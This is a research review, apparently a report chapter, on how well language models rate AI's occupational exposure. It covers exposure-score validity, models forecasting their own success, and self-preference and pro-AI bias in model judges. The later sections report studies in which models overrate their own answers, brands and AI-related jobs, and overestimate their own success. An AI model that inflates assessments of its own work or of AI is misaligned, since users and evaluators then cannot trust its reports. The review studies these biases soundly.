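One explanation for the mixed results is that exposure scores mainly identify cognitive work. *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) compared scores for 773 occupations with indices of the cognitive and manual abilities each requires. GPT-4's 2023 scores correlated at 0.70 with cognitive ability and −0.83 with manual ability. The score by Felten and colleagues correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and −0.91. Occupations with higher scores on either measure pay more, but after Rai controlled for cognitive content, higher scores went with lower pay.

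Remote work causes a similar problem. Henseke and colleagues cite Lambert and Schindler's *The Broken Ladder* (2026), which found that the scope for remote work, rather than AI exposure, accounted for the decline in early-career hiring. The British survey also suggests that exposure scores partly capture general use of digital tools. Exposure predicted use of information-sharing technology (0.239) slightly better than it predicted AI use (0.226). When the researchers controlled for workers' use of other technologies, the association with AI use fell by about a third, to 0.149.

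Language models process text, so a valid score should be higher for analysts than for roofers, and a high correlation with cognitive work is not in itself an error. Avoiding that correlation does not make a score more accurate. Webb's patent score has almost no correlation with cognitive ability (0.13), but it explained less than half as much of the variation in US workers' AI use as zeta did.

Mouchel and colleagues' results suggest that the ratings contain some information beyond the contrast between cognitive and physical work, but not much. When their seven models were given no extra material, the models' average rating separated physical from non-physical tasks with an AUROC of 0.915. Among tasks that GPT-4 had already rated as exposed, the same average identified those with recorded Claude use with an AUROC of only 0.653. Claude use is an incomplete record of AI use, which probably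 lowers the second figure, but the gap is wide. Like agreement between models, accuracy seems much higher for separating office work from manual work than for ranking office tasks.

This distinction matters to economists who use the scores to study AI's effects. If demand for office workers falls because interest rates rise or firms reverse their remote-work policies, occupations with high exposure scores will suffer more even if AI plays no part. Controlling for cognitive content or remote work helps, but the result may then depend on which model rated the jobs, as the British analysis of job adverts showed.

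### Giving the rater current evidence

A model may also misrate tasks because its knowledge of AI is out of date. Its training ends months before its release, and much of its training text describes still older systems. In May 2026, Mouchel and colleagues proposed giving the model evidence to read. For each task, a program searched about 34,000 news articles from 2025 and early 2026 and 19,000 research abstracts for relevant passages. The models also received facts about the workplace, such as how often the job requires face-to-face discussion, and instructions to divide the task into smaller steps before choosing a label.

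The researchers then took tasks that a model labeled differently with and without this material, and asked model judges and people which label was better. According to the abstract, both groups preferred the label based on evidence in over 72% of cases. In the detailed results, however, the figure for people is 70.1%, with 24.3% for the other label and 5.6% for neither.

Five people judged 200 cases, and all of them had either written the paper or belonged to the research group behind it. They saw the two labels in random order and without explanations, so they could not favour the one that cited sources. Their agreement was modest, with a kappa of 0.36, and the paper does not report that they had experience of the jobs. The model judges were GPT-5.4 Mini and Prometheus, a small model trained to evaluate other models' answers. Both also saw the explanations, and one that cites evidence may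 look more convincing even when its label is wrong. The preference is encouraging, but the human judges were not independent and the model judges could see which answer had more support.

In a larger November study with less favourable results, Mouchel and colleagues had seven models rate every O\*NET task with and without the extra material. The material lowered the average score from 0.465 to 0.311 and the number of US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 from 69 million to 39 million. It did not improve how well the scores ranked tasks by recorded Claude use (AUROC 0.813 without it, 0.797 with it). Across occupations, the correlation with Claude use rose from 0.60 to 0.66, but the rank correlation barely changed, so the gain came mostly from the spacing of the scores.

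The scores fell when the models were given the added material. If the models' main fault were underestimating recent progress, news of more capable systems should have raised the scores. Models without evidence may be too optimistic about ordinary workplaces, and reports of actual deployments may correct this. Or the instructions or workplace facts may have lowered the scores while the news had little effect. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because all the material was always added or removed together. News coverage is also much thinner for physical work than for office work, so a low score may only mean that nobody has written about AI in that job.

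The available data also can't show whether 0.311 is closer to the truth than 0.465. The researchers tried to adjust the ratings to match Claude use, but about 92% of tasks had no recorded use, so the adjustment gave half the weight to the model with the lowest scores. Use of one assistant is a poor guide to how high exposure scores should be, because it misses much of what AI could do and includes tasks on which AI helps without halving the time. For example, one task of statistical assistants is interviewing people and keeping track of their responses. All seven models rated it as unexposed, but people use Claude for it. The models may be wrong about this task, or Claude may save too little time for it to count as exposed. Finding out would require timing the work with and without AI.

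## Experiments on models predicting their own success

Experiments in which models predict their own success on coding or mathematics problems provide some of the best evidence on how well models judge what AI can do. Researchers ask a model for the probability that it will solve a problem, have it try, usually in a separate session, and compare the forecast with the result. These forecasts are easy to check, whereas timing ordinary work with and without AI is slow and expensive.

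### An example with ten problems

Suppose three models each attempt ten problems and solve six of them.

| Model | Forecasts | Average forecast | Overconfidence | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% for every problem | 90% | 30 points | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| B | 60% for every problem | 60% | 0 points | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| C | 95% for the six it solves, 80% for the four it fails | 89% | 29 points | 1.0 | 0.26 |

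Overconfidence here is the average forecast minus the success rate. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

Model A is badly overconfident and Model B is perfectly calibrated, but each gives the same forecast for every problem, so neither helps with choosing which problems to attempt. Model C is almost as overconfident as A, yet someone who used it only when its forecast was above 90% would pick exactly the six problems it solves. C's overconfidence is also easier to correct, because a record of past results would show that it fails the problems it rates at 80%. No such record would make it possible to rank problems using A's or B's identical forecasts.

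### Early results

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities. Calibration improved with model size and with examples in the prompt, but got worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above".

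The models could see possible answers in that test, so the researchers also trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly without seeing any answer. They trained them on the results of 30 attempts at each question. After training on trivia alone, the largest model was well calibrated on new trivia questions and had an AUROC of 0.86. On other kinds of task, its AUROC ranged from 0.93 for arithmetic to 0.61 for completing passages of text, and its calibration was often poor, mostly because its forecasts were too low. Adding passage completion and other tasks to the training raised the AUROC for passages to 0.85. The models had learned to predict their success mainly on the kinds of problem they were trained on.

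### Forecasts before and during coding tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut asked models to predict their own success without the special training. Their first experiment tested Llama, GPT and Claude models, the newest from late 2025, on the 1,140 Python tasks mentioned earlier. In the prompt, they warned the models that failing a task after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". They switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the problem before giving its forecast.

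Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at ranking tasks by how likely they were to succeed. Newer and larger models were not generally less overconfident or better at ranking. Claude models were an exception. The more capable ones were steadily less overconfident and tended to rank tasks better, as measured by AUROC. However, the least capable Claude models had a low AUROC, and most Claude models still had a lower one than several Llama and GPT models.

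Another experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, in which a model must fix a bug in real software. The model could take up to 70 actions, such as running a command, and gave a new forecast of its success after each one. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the forecasts to improve as the model learned more about the task. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first, because their confidence grew quickly on tasks they went on to solve. It then fell below its starting value as their confidence slowly rose on the tasks they would fail.

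Only four of the ten model configurations distinguished success from failure significantly better after finishing than after the first action. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) also found that forecasts made before starting tended to distinguish success from failure better than an ordinary review afterwards, though the difference was not always significant. A prompt to look for bugs gave the best calibration.

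### What overconfidence does to decisions

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, paying $1 for correct code and charging $1 for incorrect code. The model could decline any contract, and it could see its earlier attempts and their results. It was able to complete half the contracts, so accepting or declining all of them would earn nothing on average. A model that predicted its success perfectly would earn an average of $0.50 per offer.

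All the models remained overconfident, even though their instructions were to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or its choices and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts somewhat but became much more selective, accepting about half of the offers by the fifth contract. Profits rose for Claude Sonnet 3.5, the other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, although these models had hardly improved at telling which contracts they could complete.

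A model can earn more by being more selective, even if its discrimination stays the same. Suppose it succeeds on 70% of the contracts in the half with its highest forecasts and on 30% of the rest. If it accepts every contract, its gains and losses cancel out. If it accepts only the half with the highest forecasts, it earns 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.30), or $0.20 per contract offered. An overconfident model misses this gain because it also accepts the contracts it is likely to fail.

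The models' choices were close to rational given their own forecasts. For each level of past earnings, the researchers looked for a cut-off forecast above which the model accepted contracts, and these cut-offs reproduced nearly all the decisions. They also implied that the models preferred more money to less and disliked risk. A model that forecasts an 80% chance of success should expect to earn $0.60 from a contract, so accepting is sensible. If the true chance is 50%, it earns nothing on average. The test of rationality was fairly easy to pass, because the models gave the forecast and the decision in the same reply and could easily make them match. Still, the result suggests that correcting the forecasts would help more than teaching the models to weigh risks.

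### Hard problems and easy problems

How overconfident a model appears depends partly on how hard its problems are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on six sets of questions. The models stated their confidence along with their answers, not in advance. On average they were 88% confident and 79% accurate. They were overconfident about logic puzzles and about spotting false answers, but mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

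Those question sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers also built one in which little else varies. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true probability. As the margin widened from one year to 20, the true probability rose from 9.6% to 92.0%, but the models' average confidence rose only from 34.2% to 80.5%.

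Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have long observed it in people. It can arise simply because confidence changes too little with difficulty, even without a general tendency to overrate oneself. The effect was much smaller in the five models sold as reasoning models. Their confidence correlated at 0.94 with the true probabilities, compared with 0.48 for the six ordinary chat models.

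In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of completing tasks in a computer terminal before taking any action. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its success rate by 38 and 41 points. All the models lowered their forecasts for the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell.

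### Newer models

Models still make large errors when predicting their success on very hard problems. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* tested GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on open conjectures in August 2026. For 87 of them, the model put its chance of success at 62% on average, but it solved only nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by giving 50% every time. The model chose the conjectures itself and kept only those it rated at 50% or more. This selection made some overconfidence likely, because it favored conjectures whose chances the model had overestimated.

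The ranking was still useful. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or more, whereas 17 chosen at random would have included, on average, about 1.8 of the ones it solved. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the model solved only nine conjectures in total, some of them using linked proofs.

Success on long tasks also remains difficult to predict. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that average confidence was 77% halfway through such tasks and 65% at the end, while the success rate was 31%. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) had eight models assess their own progress while acting as embodied agents, which carry out tasks in a physical or simulated setting. The models were generally overconfident, and the AUROC of their confidence ranged from 0.53, almost chance, to 0.93.

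On shorter questions, some newer models are well calibrated. *ConfidenceBench*, a July 2026 benchmark, groups answers given with similar confidence and measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap fell from 0.198 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 0.124 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.069 for Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.5 had a wider gap than Opus 4.1, and the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the widest listed, at 0.344.

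A recent model can also underestimate its own success. In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), models rebuilt computer programs from scratch and then estimated their own test scores. GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overestimated its results, sometimes estimating a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its results, typically by more than 10 points. The hard-easy effect may explain part of the difference, since Opus 5 scored 96.8% on these tasks and Sol 82.0%, and a model that gets nearly everything right has little room to overestimate its score. The models were judging finished work, and such judgements are open to other biases as well.

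The same researchers found that a model can look well calibrated by luck. Two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both predicted that most of these tasks would take them about an hour and a half. Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average, so it looked well calibrated, while GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes and had overestimated by a factor of four. Neither model's forecasts varied much with how long a task took, so Opus 4.8, like model B in the example, got the average right but had little ability to predict which tasks would take longer.

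### Whether models know themselves better than others do

A model can be good at telling which problems it will solve without having any self-knowledge. Most models fail at hard problems, so a general sense of difficulty is enough to rank problems by its chance of success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) warns that a single score pooled across tasks mixes this sense of difficulty with real foresight. One way to separate them is to compare the model's forecasts of its own success with other models' forecasts of it.

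*LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol Pays Off* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's predictions of its own success with two other models' predictions on 423 competition mathematics problems. gpt-oss-120b predicted its own success with an AUROC of 0.859, while Gemma-3-27B predicted gpt-oss-120b's success at 0.768 and Llama-3.1-70B at 0.743. The benchmark's difficulty label scored 0.756, so the two outside models did about as well as a predictor that knew only how hard each problem was.

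An advantage for self-prediction is only one possible explanation for this result. gpt-oss-120b gave usable forecasts for only 329 of the problems, but the missing forecasts probably matter little, since the difficulty label did only slightly better on those 329 (0.773) than on the full set. A more serious concern is that gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, may have partly solved the problems before forecasting, because it sometimes ran out of space before giving a number. It may also be a better judge of mathematics than the other two models. A fairer test would have each model forecast every model's success, including its own.

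Kadavath and colleagues ran a small version of that test in 2022, using two equally large models trained on different text and trivia questions that only one of the two could answer. Each model rated its chance of answering correctly only five to seven percentage points higher on the questions it could answer than on those only the other could, which is real but weak evidence of self-knowledge.

A model may also hold information that it does not use in its stated forecasts. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicted success from a model's internal activity before the model had produced any output. The activity reflected how difficult a task was for that model, which differed from how difficult people find it.

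Studies of whether models can predict their own behaviour, as opposed to their success, disagree. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one earlier study in which models trained to predict themselves beat other models trained to predict them, and another that attributes such results to similarity between models. Three papers from August and September 2026 found little or no advantage:

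- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models on data about themselves and about each other, and found that each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.
- *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that the general ability of the predicting model mattered at least as much as whether it was predicting itself.
- *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models a record of their own past behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records, predicted the models better than they predicted themselves, with an average correlation of 0.28 against 0.19.

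Models therefore seem to predict their own success mostly from a general sense of how hard a task is, and to a modest extent from knowledge of their own abilities. This is mildly good news for job ratings, because a model that has to judge AI systems in general would lose only the self-knowledge, which contributes less.

### Training models to assess themselves

Training can improve a model's self-assessment, but it may also change the ability that the model is assessing. For example, if training ruined a model so that it failed every problem, its forecasts would be perfect as long as it always predicted failure.

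In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained six small open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, to decide whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger system. They used five attempts at each problem to determine whether a model could solve it. After training, they measured each model's abilities again and compared its decisions with the new results, not the old ones.

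With the simplest method, training the model to output the correct decision, the models kept an average of only 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. When they learned an explanation along with each decision, they kept 83 to 90%. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded a model when its decision matched the record, preserved about 100% and usually produced the best decisions. Individual abilities also seemed stable, since only 4.5% of problems changed between solvable and unsolvable, less than the 5.4% expected from chance variation between attempts.

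Reinforcement learning improved the decisions that Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, made about mathematics problems, raising its macro F1 score from 0.51 to 0.80. Macro F1 has a maximum of 1 and penalises a model that makes the same decision every time. Training only on mathematics also raised the model's score for decisions about coding problems from 0.41 to 0.57, and training only on science raised it to 0.63.

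The trained models had also learned something about their own abilities. On coding problems, their decisions still correlated at 0.22 to 0.32 with their own success after the researchers controlled for how often an unrelated model solved each problem. When the researchers controlled for the trained models' own success instead, the decisions correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09 with the other model's success. Nobody knows whether the largest models would respond to this training the same way.

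### From stated problems to job ratings

Unlike these forecasts, a job rating has no answer key. The rater also judges a broad description, such as "prepare reports", that covers thousands of easier and harder cases, and it rates a class of AI systems that may not include the rater itself.

The last difference may affect the answer. In 4,100 short sessions, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked models how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Claude Fable 5's estimates for the professional were about four times as long as those for itself, and GPT-5.6 Sol's were about three times as long. Both models' estimates for themselves were slightly shorter than those for a frontier AI agent. An exposure rating depends on this kind of comparison between a person and an AI system, and the models' training text mostly describes older systems.

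Models are better at ranking than at estimating absolute values, and this is the finding most likely to generalize. It appears in coding, in mathematics and among embodied agents, and it matches the exposure studies, where models agreed far more on the order of jobs than on their scores. Another finding likely to generalize is that newer models are not necessarily better judges. Barkan and colleagues found no steady improvement outside the Claude family, and average exposure scores have not changed consistently between model generations either.

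The hard-easy effect probably applies to ratings of jobs too. A rater that responds too weakly to difficulty should rate the least suitable jobs too high and the most suitable ones too low. The models' scores in the farming study and GPT-4's 2023 scores both fit this pattern. This is not proof, because errors in the human scores could produce the same pattern. The highest scores in any noisy set tend to be high partly by chance.

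Models' overconfidence about their own success suggests, but does not show, that they also exaggerate what AI can do for a job. The civil service models scored tasks slightly lower than the reviewers did, and Opus 5 underrated its own work. The size of the error varies even more than its direction, from 13 points on some terminal tasks to more than 50 on open conjectures, so one cannot correct an exposure score by subtracting an error measured in these experiments.

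Training for self-assessment is also hard to transfer to exposure ratings, because it needs thousands of recorded successes and failures, and exposure ratings have none. Researchers could collect them using the MIT project that turned O\*NET tasks into realistic examples. They could ask a model to rate each task's exposure and forecast its own success on the matching example, then have the model attempt it and workers grade the result. That would show whether a model gets exposure wrong on the same tasks where it misjudges its own success.

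## Experiments on models favouring their own output

Researchers often use a language model to grade work that no automatic test can check, such as an essay, and the model may be grading its own output. A model shows self-preference if it scores its own output higher than the quality warrants. A model with this bias might also overrate what AI can do in a job, but that is a separate claim with much less evidence.

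### How a judge compares two answers

In a typical test, the judge reads a question and two unsigned answers, then replies with the letter of the better one. Many judges favour the answer in a particular position, so researchers ask twice, swapping the order the second time. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and two Chinese models this way, and each model changed its verdict on more than 45% of pairs.

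A judge that usually chooses its own answers may simply write better ones. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B in 52.3% of cases, which looks like a slight self-preference. But a reference panel of three other models chose Qwen's answers in 54.5% of cases. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the reference judgement:

self-preference = how often the judge chooses its own answer − how often the reference panel chooses it

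For Qwen this difference is 52.3 − 54.5, or −2.2 percentage points, so it slightly underrated its own output. The reference panel can also be wrong. In a check on 100 pairs, it agreed with human annotators on 74, although the overall win rates were close (66% from the panel and 63% from the annotators).

Measured self-preference also depends on the quality gap between the answers. Chen and colleagues model the chance that a judge chooses its own answer as σ(quality gap + bias), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). With a bias of 0.4 and two equally good answers, the chance rises from 50% to 60%. If the judge's answer is much better, with a quality gap of 3, the same bias raises the chance only from 95.3% to 96.8%. Two judges with the same bias can therefore get very different self-preference scores if their answers are compared with those of different models.

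### Recognition, familiarity and uncertainty

In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, point out that a model may favour its own text because it writes in a style it considers good, rather than because it recognises the text as its own.

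Also in 2024, Koki Wataoka, Tsubasa Takahashi and Ryokan Ri traced the preference to familiarity. Judges favoured text with low perplexity, meaning text they could easily predict. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model generates words it rates as likely. If familiarity is the whole explanation, a judge should favour equally predictable text from other sources just as much.

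Much of the measured self-preference may come from uncertainty. A judge that could not answer a question itself often cannot tell which of two answers is better, and will sometimes choose its own by chance. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. Llama-3.1-8B gave its own inferior answers a 39.1% chance of being the better one, and other models' inferior answers about 32.3%. Only the 6.8-point difference is evidence of self-preference.

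They repeated four earlier studies with this control, including the one by Chen and colleagues. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and half of the experiments no longer showed a significant effect.

The control also changes the apparent effect of model size. Chen and colleagues had concluded that larger judges are less biased, because their bias score fell from 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 2.1 for one with 14 billion parameters. But a judge that chooses at random picks its own answer half the time, so if its answers deserve to win only 8% of the time, it scores 42 points with no self-preference. The table shows Roytburg and colleagues' results for the same family of models on questions where the judge's own answer was worse.

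| Qwen2.5 judge (parameters) | Average probability given to its own worse answer | Difference from other models' equally poor answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The larger judges made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes were more biased towards their own answers, so a larger judge is not necessarily more impartial. The comparison is imperfect because each judge's own answer was worse on a different set of questions.

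### Which models favour themselves

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models as judges on pairs of answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10, and a pair counted as equal if the two answers' average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each judge saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers measured how often it chose its own answer both times. As a baseline, they measured how often it chose a preselected answer both times from pairs written entirely by other models.

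| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points |
| Kimi-Dev-72B | 12.5% | 24.2% | −11.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Seven of the 20 models could not reliably identify the better answer even when the difference in quality was large, so their results mean little. Of the other 13, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four favoured other models' answers by more than 8 points, and three were in between.

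The baseline probably doesn't remove the effect of style. Suppose every judge tends to choose longer answers and LongCat writes the longest. LongCat would then often choose its own answers because of their length. In the baseline, the preselected answer is sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than the other, so the preference for length cancels out. Some of LongCat's 30.7 points could therefore reflect a preference that other judges share.

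A judge's bias also varies with the task. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) compared the scores that ten judges gave their own answers with the scores the other judges gave those answers. The judges' own scores ranged from 38% lower for GPT-4o to 90% higher for GLM-4-Flash. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada et al., 2026), however, GPT-4o mildly favoured its own image captions, as did all 12 models tested. A bias measured on one task is therefore a poor basis for correcting a judge's scores on another.

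Some apparent self-preference may be a preference for AI-written text in general. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently favoured their own versions of résumés over human-written ones. The results were mixed when the competing version came from another model.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in writing style by having ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each repeatedly choose 20 story ideas from a prewritten list of 200. All ten then scored the selections on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made them. Seven of the models gave their own selections a higher average score than the others.

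This preference fell to an average of 0.003 points after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. Individual judges still differed, with a standard deviation of roughly half a point in an analysis that included all ten, so an average near zero does not show that any particular judge is unbiased. The models' choices were also distinctive enough that a simple program could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. The result suggests that much self-preference depends on how a text is written rather than on its ideas.

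### Model families and preference leakage

Barring a model from judging its own work may not prevent bias, because judges can also favour other models from their own family. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges checked answers to health questions against lists of criteria. Gemma judges tended to overrate other Gemma models, and one overrated itself by nearly 11 points. Llama judges showed no strong preference for themselves or their family.

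Koyama and colleagues found a similar pattern among four captioning models built on Qwen. Of the 12 scores these models gave one another, nine were higher than expected given the captions' quality and each judge's strictness. Of all the other possible groups of four among the study's 12 models, only one had more of these raised scores. An older model, LLaVA-1.5, also favoured two successors whose developers had reused parts of its training pipeline.

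Developers often train a "student" model on text written by another model. Preference leakage occurs when a judge favours a student because the judge is related to the model that wrote the training text. The two may be the same model, one may derive from the other, or they may belong to the same family. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found this bias with several models and benchmarks, and concluded that it is harder to detect than other known biases of model judges. A student may have a different name and developer from the judge, so someone choosing a neutral judge would need to know what text the student was trained on.

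### Reducing the bias

The table shows the measured effects of six remedies. The caption scores from Koyama and colleagues measure, in standard deviations, how a judge's rating of a model's captions differs from other judges' ratings. Zero means no preference, and the maximum is about 3.3.

| Remedy | Study | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hide who produced the work | Chae and colleagues | Work labelled as the judge's own scored about 0.4 points higher out of 7 than the same work labelled as another model's |
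| Rewrite both answers in one style | Chen and colleagues | Bias fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 8.4 to 5.9 for Qwen2.5-7B |
| Supply human reference answers | Koyama and colleagues | Score fell from 1.08 to 0.55 for GPT-4o but rose from 1.84 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Compare answers on five criteria separately | Yang and colleagues | Bias fell by 31.5% on average in four biased judges |
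| Combine five different judges | Koyama and colleagues | Scores for the members' captions were between −0.90 and 0.67, compared with 1.05 to 3.03 when each member judged its own |
| Adjust each judge towards the consensus | Zhang and colleagues | Deviations on one dataset narrowed from between −21% and +56% to between −15% and +4% |

All ten judges in the study gave higher scores to work labelled as their own, and labels raised scores even when they were false. Hiding names is easy and removes this effect, but it does not disguise a familiar style. Rewriting the answers can disguise the style, though it may also make the two answers more equal in quality, which alone would lower the measured bias of an unsure judge.

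Much of the average reduction in bias from using separate criteria came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The other three judges' bias fell by less than a fifth on average. Asking a judge to reason before its verdict is not a reliable substitute. Yang and colleagues found that it sometimes slightly increased the bias, and Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence that it helps.

Mixed panels look more promising. The five-judge panel for captions matched human ratings slightly better than GPT-4o alone on one benchmark and slightly worse on another. The judges' average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81 after the adjustment by Zhang and colleagues, who warn, however, that moving towards the consensus could reinforce a bias that most judges share, such as favouring long answers.

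### Attitudes to a model's own name and maker

Lehr and colleagues ran 72 experiments on eight models to study whether models favour their own brand, as distinct from their own text. In the basic test, a model received a list of positive words, such as "wonderful", and negative words, such as "hate", and wrote either its own name or another name after each. A model with no preference would favour its own name in 50% of its answers. When tested on their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured their own names in 87 to 98% of answers.

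When the researchers used GPT-4o through the API, the preference vanished (51 to 53%). The website probably gives the model a hidden instruction that it is ChatGPT, and the API does not, so the researchers could use the API to assign the model a true or false identity.

| GPT-4o's preference | Told it is ChatGPT | Told it is a rival model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT over Gemini | 94% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI over Google | 98% | 10% |
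| Sam Altman (OpenAI's chief executive) over Sundar Pichai (Google's) | 38% | 9% |

GPT-4o favoured whichever model and company matched its assigned identity. It preferred Google CEO Sundar Pichai under both identities, but less strongly when told it was ChatGPT. The assigned identity had less effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which showed no clear preference between Gemini and GPT when told it was GPT. The effect also appeared with Kingo, an AI model the researchers made up.

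Lehr and colleagues argue that the models were not just playing a role, because telling them to be neutral made little difference. This is fairly weak evidence, since a model told to be neutral could still play ChatGPT and answer as it expects ChatGPT would. Either way, the wording of a hidden instruction can affect the result.

### From brands to ratings of capability

Lehr and colleagues also had models rate AI products, which is closer to rating capability. On a seven-point scale, GPT-4o rated the safety of a medical chatbot at 4.77 if the chatbot ran on GPT and 4.61 if it ran on Gemini. When GPT-4o was told that it was Gemini, it rated the GPT version at 4.57 and the Gemini version at 5.12. It favoured the product that matched its assigned identity in all eight such comparisons, including those of security software.

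Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in four of eight comparisons, and only when the researchers had told it that it was a rival model. When it was told its true identity, it never significantly favoured products that ran on Gemini, and in one comparison it favoured Claude. The preferences that were near-total in the word test were only fractions of a point here, so a word test greatly exaggerates the effect to expect in a product rating.

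A more direct test is to ask models which AI systems are best. *DarkBench* (2025) includes questions such as "Which single AI model do you think is the most advanced?" But a model that names its own maker's product may be right, so *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (Dubash and Friedler, 2026) compared models' rankings of AI products with benchmark results. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ranked their own company's products 0.2 positions too high on average, equivalent to moving a product up one place in every fifth ranking. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's models. Some of it may not be favouritism, because benchmarks measure quality imperfectly and a model may know more about its maker's products than about newer rivals.

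A model could treat all AI companies equally and still overrate AI as a whole. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to estimate salaries for 1,002 AI jobs and 1,002 similar jobs outside AI. The models overestimated the AI salaries by 11.0% on average and the others by 3.5%. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the estimate by 10.2%, although the AI jobs in the matched pairs actually paid only 2.7% more.

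The true gap may be larger than 2.7%, because the salary records contained the prevailing wage, an official going rate, rather than what each employer paid. A second test avoided this problem by having the models estimate how many degrees and other qualifications colleges had awarded. They overestimated the numbers for AI programmes by about 28% more than for similar computing programmes. All 11 models showed a bias towards AI in both tests. However, the tests covered AI's pay and popularity as a field, and the results may not predict how the models rate AI's ability to do a job such as bookkeeping.

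This general bias is the most relevant of the three to exposure ratings, because the usual rubric names no company and the rater sees a task description rather than a model's answer. Self-preference matters more when models are used to check the resulting labels, as Mouchel and colleagues recognised when they did this.

Henseke and colleagues provide an indirect test of whether models' ratings of exposure agree more with each other than with people's ratings. Their index, built from nine models' ratings, correlates at 0.758 with the human-rated version of the Eloundou index and at 0.753 with the GPT-4-rated version. If the nine models' ratings were closer to GPT-4's than to people's, the second correlation should be higher than the first, especially as five of the nine are GPT models.

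This is reassuring about which jobs the models rate as more exposed, but correlations cannot show whether the models overrate AI across all jobs. The two older versions are also not fully independent, because the researchers tuned GPT-4's prompt to match their own labels.

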